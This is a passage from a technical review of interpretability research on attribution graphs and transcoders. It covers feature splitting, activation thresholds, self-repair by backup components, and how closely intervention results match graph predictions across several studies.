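Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a general "say during" feature would be, but found none. In a CLT with 300,000 features, one feature was active on six of the prompts. In the largest CLT, with 30 million features, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt. Each feature may represent a different context that calls for the word. Researchers call this feature splitting. It gets worse as the CLT grows, but a smaller CLT captures less of the model's computation.

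Splitting can make a correct circuit look wrong in two ways. A "during" feature taken from one prompt may be inactive on another, so suppressing it there has no effect. And if several such features are active together, suppressing one leaves the others active. Suppose six features each add 1 to the "during" logit, which is 3 higher than the runner-up's. Counting only those two words, the probability of "during" is about 95%. Setting one feature to zero lowers it to 88%, and the model still outputs "during". Setting all six to zero lowers it to 5%. An experimenter who records only the top token would see no effect from any single feature, so it is better to record the logit difference.

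Changing the whole supernode can reveal an effect that changing a single feature hides. On the acronym prompt, three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters there. The supernode can still be incomplete, because researchers normally choose its members from the pruned graph, and pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and about 20% of the explained behaviour. Some of the missing nodes may have the same role, so it is worth looking for them in the unpruned graph. Part of the concept may also be in the reconstruction error, which no change to a feature can remove.

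A supernode can also hide an effect if it groups features that raise a later feature with features that lower it, because suppressing them together cancels part of the effect. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer groups whose members promote each other and push later nodes in the same direction. The experimenter can check the signs of the edges before running the experiment.

### Thresholds and features that start inactive

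The edges of an attribution graph describe changes in a feature's pre-activation, but experimenters often record its activation, which is zero below the JumpReLU threshold. Suppose a target feature has a pre-activation of 0.5 and a threshold of 1.5. An injection that raises the pre-activation by 0.6, as the graph predicts, leaves the activation at zero, so an experimenter who tried only this injection would report no effect. Doubling the injection brings the pre-activation to 1.7, which is above the threshold, so the activation also becomes 1.7.

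An experimenter can check for this by recording pre-activations. If the software returns only activations, the experimenter can compute the pre-activation by taking the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the transcoder's input and adding any bias. The threshold is part of the transcoder, and the neurons in the original MLP may respond more gradually, so the logits can change while the target's activation stays at zero. Recording both the logits and the target's activation helps to locate where the predicted chain stops.

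Some effects are hard to notice because the affected feature isn't in the graph. By default, attribution graphs include only active features, but a feature can matter because something is keeping it inactive. In Haiku, features for familiar people and questions suppress "can't answer" features. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph doesn't show that suppressing the "known entity" features could make the model say it doesn't know.

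Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives 6 by default and −8 from the "known entity" features, for a pre-activation of −2. Halving the "known entity" features changes their contribution to −4, which raises the pre-activation to 2 and switches the feature on. Reducing them by only a quarter raises it to 0, so the feature stays off and the intervention has no visible effect. Even when halving them works, measuring only the nodes in the graph would miss the "can't answer" feature, because it was off in the original run and so isn't in the graph.

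Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name such as Michael Jordan and one with an unknown name such as "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features active on at least one prompt in each pair. A researcher who suspects a particular inactive feature can add it to the graph. For cases without an obvious comparison, Ameisen and colleagues raise the possibility of ablating features one at a time and listing the inactive ones that become active.

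### Later layers restore the output

A model can partly recover from the removal of a component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer made another compensate, and that late MLP layers tend to suppress the most likely token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to individual heads in several models, and described self-repair as imperfect, noisy and varying in amount from head to head.

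Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much of a removal's effect backup heads can hide. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", and three attention heads do much of the copying. Removing all three lowered the correct name's logit margin over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29. This small drop understates the heads' importance, because eight backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two removals did separately.

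They find such backups by ablating each candidate component twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary components, and ranking candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Beyond this circuit, the ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.123, so it is a much weaker guide there.

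Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components don't switch on in response to damage. They already push against the signal in the intact model, and the push weakens when the signal does. The researchers asked four open models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. They then changed those neurons by a controlled amount $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the opposite answer and 0 is halfway between. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the correct verdict followed a nearly straight line,

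$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component supports the verdict more as the signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The fitted lines also predicted held-out results at intermediate values of $\lambda$ fairly well. Normalisation, which rescales what remains after an ablation, explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked. The study covers one task, and the researchers picked components that write words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of opposing to supporting components probably won't hold elsewhere.

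The two accounts overlap. The eight backup heads in GPT-2 small already contributed before the primary heads were removed, and their response grew gradually as more were removed. Ahmad and colleagues tested the ten heads in that circuit that they could intervene on, and seven followed the straight line, all with negative slopes.

If other components oppose a feature's effect in proportion to its size, they mute a small injected change by the same fraction as a large one. If a feature adds 4 to a logit by one route and lowers it by 3 through components that oppose it, setting the feature to zero lowers the logit by only 1. The influence score that researchers use to prune graphs can still make this feature look important, because it sums the absolute values of the edges, so opposing paths raise the score instead of cancelling. If the components compensate only when most of the signal is gone,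 small changes will have their full effect and large ones proportionally less. Varying the steering factor can help distinguish the two cases.

A more direct check is to stop the compensation. Gong and colleagues removed the three primary heads. Holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model then removed a further 0.57 of the margin. A similar experiment with per-layer transcoders would suppress the source feature, find the later features whose activations rise from $a$ to $a'$, and subtract $(a'-a)\,d$ at each of their layers. If the output then changes as the graph predicted, those features were compensating. Gong and colleagues tested only attention heads, so this adaptation is untested.

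Freezing attention can also make an effect easier to see. To change where Haiku attended, Kamath and colleagues had to steer 3 to 10% of all its heads, and they suspect that other heads later in the model attended in place of the ones they changed. When they froze the patterns of all other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many. Because freezing attention hides the "correct answer" features but helps reveal this effect, there is good reason to run both versions.

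### When a null result counts against the circuit

The prediction has to be for the same experiment as the measurement. In the example with features A, B and C, a run that ends at layer 5 should leave C's input at 3.0 even if the graph is right, so measuring 3.0 is no evidence against the graph. The experimenter can get the right prediction by making the same change in the local replacement model, with the same layers and attention patterns fixed. If the change has no effect there either, the experiment couldn't have detected one.

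If B's pre-activation falls by the amount the edge predicts, the write reached the right place at the right scale. A null result may still only mean that the setup is insensitive, so the experimenter also needs a positive control. A second feature known to affect the same output should do so under the same settings.

If the whole B supernode falls and the layers after it are free to change, but C's pre-activation still doesn't move, the original model probably doesn't use the link from B to C on this prompt. Lindsey and colleagues say that effects beyond the fixed layers can differ from the graph's predictions because mechanisms the graph missed may overwhelm the predicted effect, or because the indirect path may not exist in the original model. Comparing the MLP outputs between B and C before and after the injection can help distinguish these cases. The path exists if the outputs change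 as predicted but something else offsets them, and it probably doesn't if they stay the same.

The meaning of an unchanged answer also depends on the claim being tested. If the model keeps its answer after the experimenter suppresses a supernode, this counts against the claim that the answer depends on those features, but not against the claim that they contribute to it. On the Dallas question, Lindsey and colleagues found a two-step path through Texas alongside a shortcut, so the model could still answer "Austin" without the Texas features even if the two-step path were real. Ameisen and colleagues similarly warn that requiring a mechanism to be necessary is too strict if several work in parallel.

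Failing to find a feature is weaker evidence of absence than a failed injection. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhyme words in only about half of the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned rhymes in the other poems or the CLT had no features for them.

Each check also gives the predicted effect another chance to appear by accident. An experimenter is searching for a result if they move the end layer, unfreeze attention, enlarge the supernode and raise the steering factor until something happens, just as they would be if they reported only the best end layer. The controls need to go through the same sequence of checks, and if they start to produce the effect too, the original null result stands.

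## How well do measured effects match the graph's predictions?

Graphs predict fairly well which later features will respond most when an experimenter changes an earlier one. They predict the size of the response much less well, and predicted and measured effects agree less the more layers apart the features are. The most systematic evidence comes from the 18-layer model, where Ameisen and colleagues tested whole graphs as well as chosen circuits. Studies of other models mostly changed different layers by different amounts and measured different things, so we can compare few of their results directly.

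### Removing every feature in 20 graphs

The prediction in this test is the influence of one feature on another, which adds up all the paths between them in the graph. To calculate it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they become shares that sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, the influences are

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

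where $A$ covers direct edges, $A^2$ covers paths through one intermediate node, and so on. Suppose a source feature supplies a quarter of a target's input directly. It also supplies half the input of an intermediate feature, which supplies another quarter of the target's input. Its influence on the target is then 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375.

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, using constrained patching from each feature's own layer, $i$, to layer $i+2$. They measured the effect on each downstream feature as its change in activation divided by its original activation, and ignored the sign because influence is unsigned. The Spearman correlation between influence and measured effect, which compares only rankings, averaged 0.72. In scatter plots for three prompts, few pairs of features had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large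 effect.

Direct edges could account for a good part of this correlation. If the target reads at one of the three layers after the source's, the experimenter has fixed every MLP output between them, so the target's input changes only through the direct edge. In the example, the measured change would include the share of 0.25 but not the 0.125 that passes through the intermediate feature. The CLT for this model has 17 layers, and 45 of the 136 possible pairs of layers are at most three layers apart. If features were spread evenly across layers, about a third of the source-target pairs would test only direct edges.

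For more distant targets, the original MLPs from layer $i+3$ onwards can respond, but the source's first three writes still reach the target directly. CLTs also shorten paths, which makes direct edges more important. On the prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, the average path from a prompt token to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. A three-step path contains only one edge between features.

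The fixed range can also lower the correlation, because influence includes indirect paths that the experiment blocks. Two analyses of the same data would help separate these effects. One would correlate the measured effects with direct edges alone, and the other would include only targets at least four layers after the source.

Ignoring the sign makes the test easier too, since a feature that inhibits its target counts as a success even if the graph shows it exciting the target. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tests signed edges between sparse autoencoder features. On 300 held-out conversations, it compares the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph with the measured change in the target's preactivation, and finds substantial agreement. The edges are first-order approximations of the model's response, so the way they are computed doesn't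 guarantee this agreement. The test covers only the strongest edges, so it doesn't show whether the weaker ones are right.

### From features to the output

In a companion test, also on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature, using constrained patching over several ranges of layers, and measured the KL divergence between the output distributions with and without it. The feature's influence on the logit through all paths predicted this divergence best, followed by its direct edge to the logit and then its activation.

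This test compares influence with direct edges, so it gives better evidence that the graph's multi-step paths correspond to something in the original model. It doesn't show that the individual paths are right, because a feature with many strong connections would probably change the output a lot whichever route its effect took.

Influence is also a poor guide to how the output will change. The sets of most influential features that Birardi and Paulo tried on the Dallas question rarely produced "Austin", although they had 1.09 to 2.93 times as much influence as the labelled groups. The labelled groups produced "Austin" for 40 of the other 49 states, and hand-labelled groups did so for 38. The experimenter has to know what the features represent to produce a particular answer.

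### Pushing the original and the replacement model

The third test by Ameisen and colleagues compares the whole local replacement model with the original model. They apply the same perturbation to both models at one token position, with attention patterns frozen in both. At each later layer, they compare the two models' changes in activations relative to their unperturbed runs. Inactive features can become active in the replacement model, so the test includes knock-on effects.

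The perturbations were encoder vectors, random directions and changes to an earlier feature. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. In a breakdown for the largest CLT, the cosine similarity one layer later was between about 0.6 and 0.8.

A little algebra relates the two measures. Suppose the change in the original model has length 1, the change in the replacement model has length $r$, and their cosine similarity is $c$. The squared error relative to the original change is

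$$1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

With $c = 0.8$ and an error of 0.4, $r$ is either 0.6 or 1.0, so the replacement model's response is either somewhat too small or about the right size. If $r$ were 2 and $c$ were still 0.8, the error would be 1.8, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting no change.

Ameisen and colleagues found something similar over more layers. Errors in the direction of the response grew gradually with depth, while errors in its size could become catastrophic. Larger dictionaries made the size errors worse and the direction errors slightly worse, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs better. The researchers suspect that freezing the normalisation denominators distorts the size of the response, but this doesn't obviously explain why larger dictionaries do worse, because the replacement model freezes the denominators whatever the dictionary size.

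Per-layer transcoders had cosine similarities broadly similar to the CLT's. Their error was lower than the CLT's one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest transcoders it built up slightly faster over several layers. The researchers suggest that the CLT may benefit from its shorter paths. Because normalised error depends on the size of the perturbation, they scaled each perturbation of a layer 5 feature so that it changed layer 6 by the same proportion.

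### Why the case studies succeed anyway

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this decay seems inconsistent with the success of their case studies, and suspect that a combination of factors explains the discrepancy. They describe the case studies as very coarse tests, in which they usually changed whole supernodes, checked only the direction of the effects, and reported the range of layers with the largest effect.

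In the addition problem, suppressing the features for an operand's last digit also suppressed the later last-digit features but left the features for the approximate size of the sum mostly intact. The graph passes this kind of test if the later last-digit features fall a lot and the size features fall little, so it might pass even if its prediction for either effect were off by a factor of two.

Grouping features may also average out errors. If the graph's predictions for six equally important features were each off by about 50%, in unrelated ways, the prediction for their sum would be off by only about 20%. Grouping helps less if the errors share a cause, such as a missing denominator.

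The researchers conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level. The descriptions predict effects reasonably well a few layers after a change, but much worse many layers after it.

### Qwen models and the choice between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen compared graphs and interventions on groups of examples in Qwen-3 models. When a model correctly chose "an", more of the graph's influence passed through the features for the planned word than when it failed. For "a", the difference was smaller and reversed. The interventions matched this pattern. Suppressing or strengthening those features strongly affected the probability of the correct article when it was "an" but barely affected it when it was "a".

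Another experiment controlled for direct effects by strengthening or ablating the planned-word features while freezing the model's other features. The effects became much weaker, and strengthening the features hurt performance as often as it helped. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through other features, as the graph indicated. Zeroing randomly chosen features occasionally hurt performance, but strengthening them didn't improve it.

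The control for direct effects is evidence for a multi-step path in the original model, but it doesn't measure how accurately the graph predicts each feature's effect.

### Concept probes as targets

Palit and colleagues compared graphs for a concept with graphs for the next token. They represented each concept by a linear probe, which measures how far the residual stream points in a given direction. They used CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with 50 prompts per concept.

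For toxicity in Gemma, removing the probe-only features, those found only in the probe's graph, lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3. Removing the token-only features lowered it by only 0.7, but changed the top token. In Llama, Palit and colleagues removed about 244 probe-only features for toxicity without changing the top token, while removing about 203 token-only features changed it every time, so the number of features removed doesn't explain the difference.

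But some of these results were almost guaranteed. A probe's score is a linear function of the residual stream, like a logit before normalisation, so removing features with direct edges to the probe tends to change the score. Features in layers after the probe can't affect it. The truthfulness probe in Llama reads at layer 1 of a 16-layer model, so most of the roughly 359 token-only features probably couldn't have changed its score.

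The sizes of the effects also varied. For sentiment in Llama, removing the probe-only features moved the score from −0.47 to +2.40. Palit and colleagues describe this as reducing its magnitude, but the score changed sign and ended about five times as far from zero. They don't state which layers they wrote to, whether they kept the reconstruction error or whether they froze attention, so we can't tell how much of each effect came from the original MLPs.

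### Images as input and output

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, traced circuits in Gemma 3 4B, which takes images as well as text. They gave it a picture of Mars and the text "This is the planet", then suppressed features for the appearance of Mars and activated features for Earth found using a picture of Earth. The later features and the output changed to Earth-related concepts.

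They write the changes as in a per-layer injection, but into a model with transcoders in place of its MLPs. They treat the reconstruction error as a graph node that doesn't alter this model's forward pass, which suggests that the experiments drop the error. The result therefore shows that the circuit works in the substitute model. They judge the result by inspection and don't report effect sizes.

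Mazur and colleagues offer more evidence from an original model, FLUX.1, which generates an image over several denoising steps and, in its early layers, keeps separate residual streams for the prompt and the image. In their graphs for image features, the share of attribution from the prompt stream fell from 89.9% at the first of four steps to 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the prompt features for a cat during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two removed it from none.

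Another experiment used a feature that is active on the word "dog" and has negative edges to cat features. Inverting it alone never produced a cat in 36 images, as expected, because other features still represented the dog. Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog in 29 images but produced a cat in only one. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1% of images. The combined experiment used weaker factors than the separate ones, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they fit the inhibition shown in the graph.

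The graph was less clearly useful in the colour experiment, which used requests such as a white stop sign. Features chosen from the graph gave the requested colour in 82.1% of images, against 76.7% for features chosen because they were active together with the target, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The features chosen from the graph destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, against 21.7% for the others. All these steering experiments left out the edited layer's reconstruction error.

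Mazur and colleagues tested influence directly by subtracting a feature's contribution from the true MLP output at its own layer and position, which preserved the reconstruction error. They did this for the 30 most influential features in each of 86 graphs and measured how the others' preactivations changed. The mean Spearman correlation between predicted influence and measured change was 0.68 for graphs that explained image features and 0.55 for those that explained prompt features, with individual graphs ranging from 0.32 to 0.90. Feature pairs with similar predicted influence could differ tenfold or more in their actual effect.

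### Which results can be compared

The entries below list each study's main choices. The value is the feature's new activation, given as a multiple of the original if the study used a factor.

| Study | Dictionary and model | Layers written | Error | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, feature to feature | CLT, 18-layer model | $i$ to $i+2$, held fixed | Kept | 0 | Spearman 0.72 |
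| Ameisen and colleagues, feature to output | CLT, 18-layer model | Several ranges, held fixed | Kept | 0 | Influence predicts better than direct edges |
| Ameisen and colleagues, comparison of models | CLT and per-layer, 18-layer model | One starting layer per perturbation | Stored in the replacement model | Varied perturbations | Cosine about 0.8 after one layer, then decay |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Per-layer, Qwen-3 | Feature's own layer | Kept | 0 or 5 | Effect mostly on "an", much weaker with other features frozen |
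| Birardi and Paulo | CLT, Gemma 2 2B | Later layers, live | Kept | 20 by default for amplified features | 72.8% of state-capital swaps |
| Palit and colleagues | CLT, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Not stated | Not stated | Ablated | Probe and token effects mostly separate |
| Yang and colleagues | Per-layer, Gemma 3 4B | Feature's own layer | Apparently dropped | Chosen target values | Judged by inspection |
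| Mazur and colleagues, ablation | Per-layer, FLUX.1 | Feature's own layer, live | Kept | 0 | Spearman 0.68 and 0.55 |
| Mazur and colleagues, steering | Per-layer, FLUX.1 | Feature's own layer, live | Dropped at the edited layer | Down to −80 | 82.1% requested colour |

The Spearman correlations of 0.72 and 0.68 are the most comparable results, since both relate influence to the effect of removing one feature. Mazur and colleagues let all the later MLPs and attention heads respond, so less of their result follows from arithmetic alone. Other differences probably lowered their correlation. Influence is a share of a target's input, but they measured the effect in raw units. If a feature supplies half the input of two targets with preactivations of 2 and 20, it has the same influence on both, but its direct effects are 1 and 10. Dividing by the target's original activation, as Ameisen and colleagues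 did, removes this difference.

The 86 graphs also came from the case studies, so they weren't an independent sample. A cleaner comparison would run the live version on the 18-layer model's 20 prompts, with that model's per-layer transcoders, and would measure how well influence predicts an ablation's effect when no range of MLP outputs is fixed.
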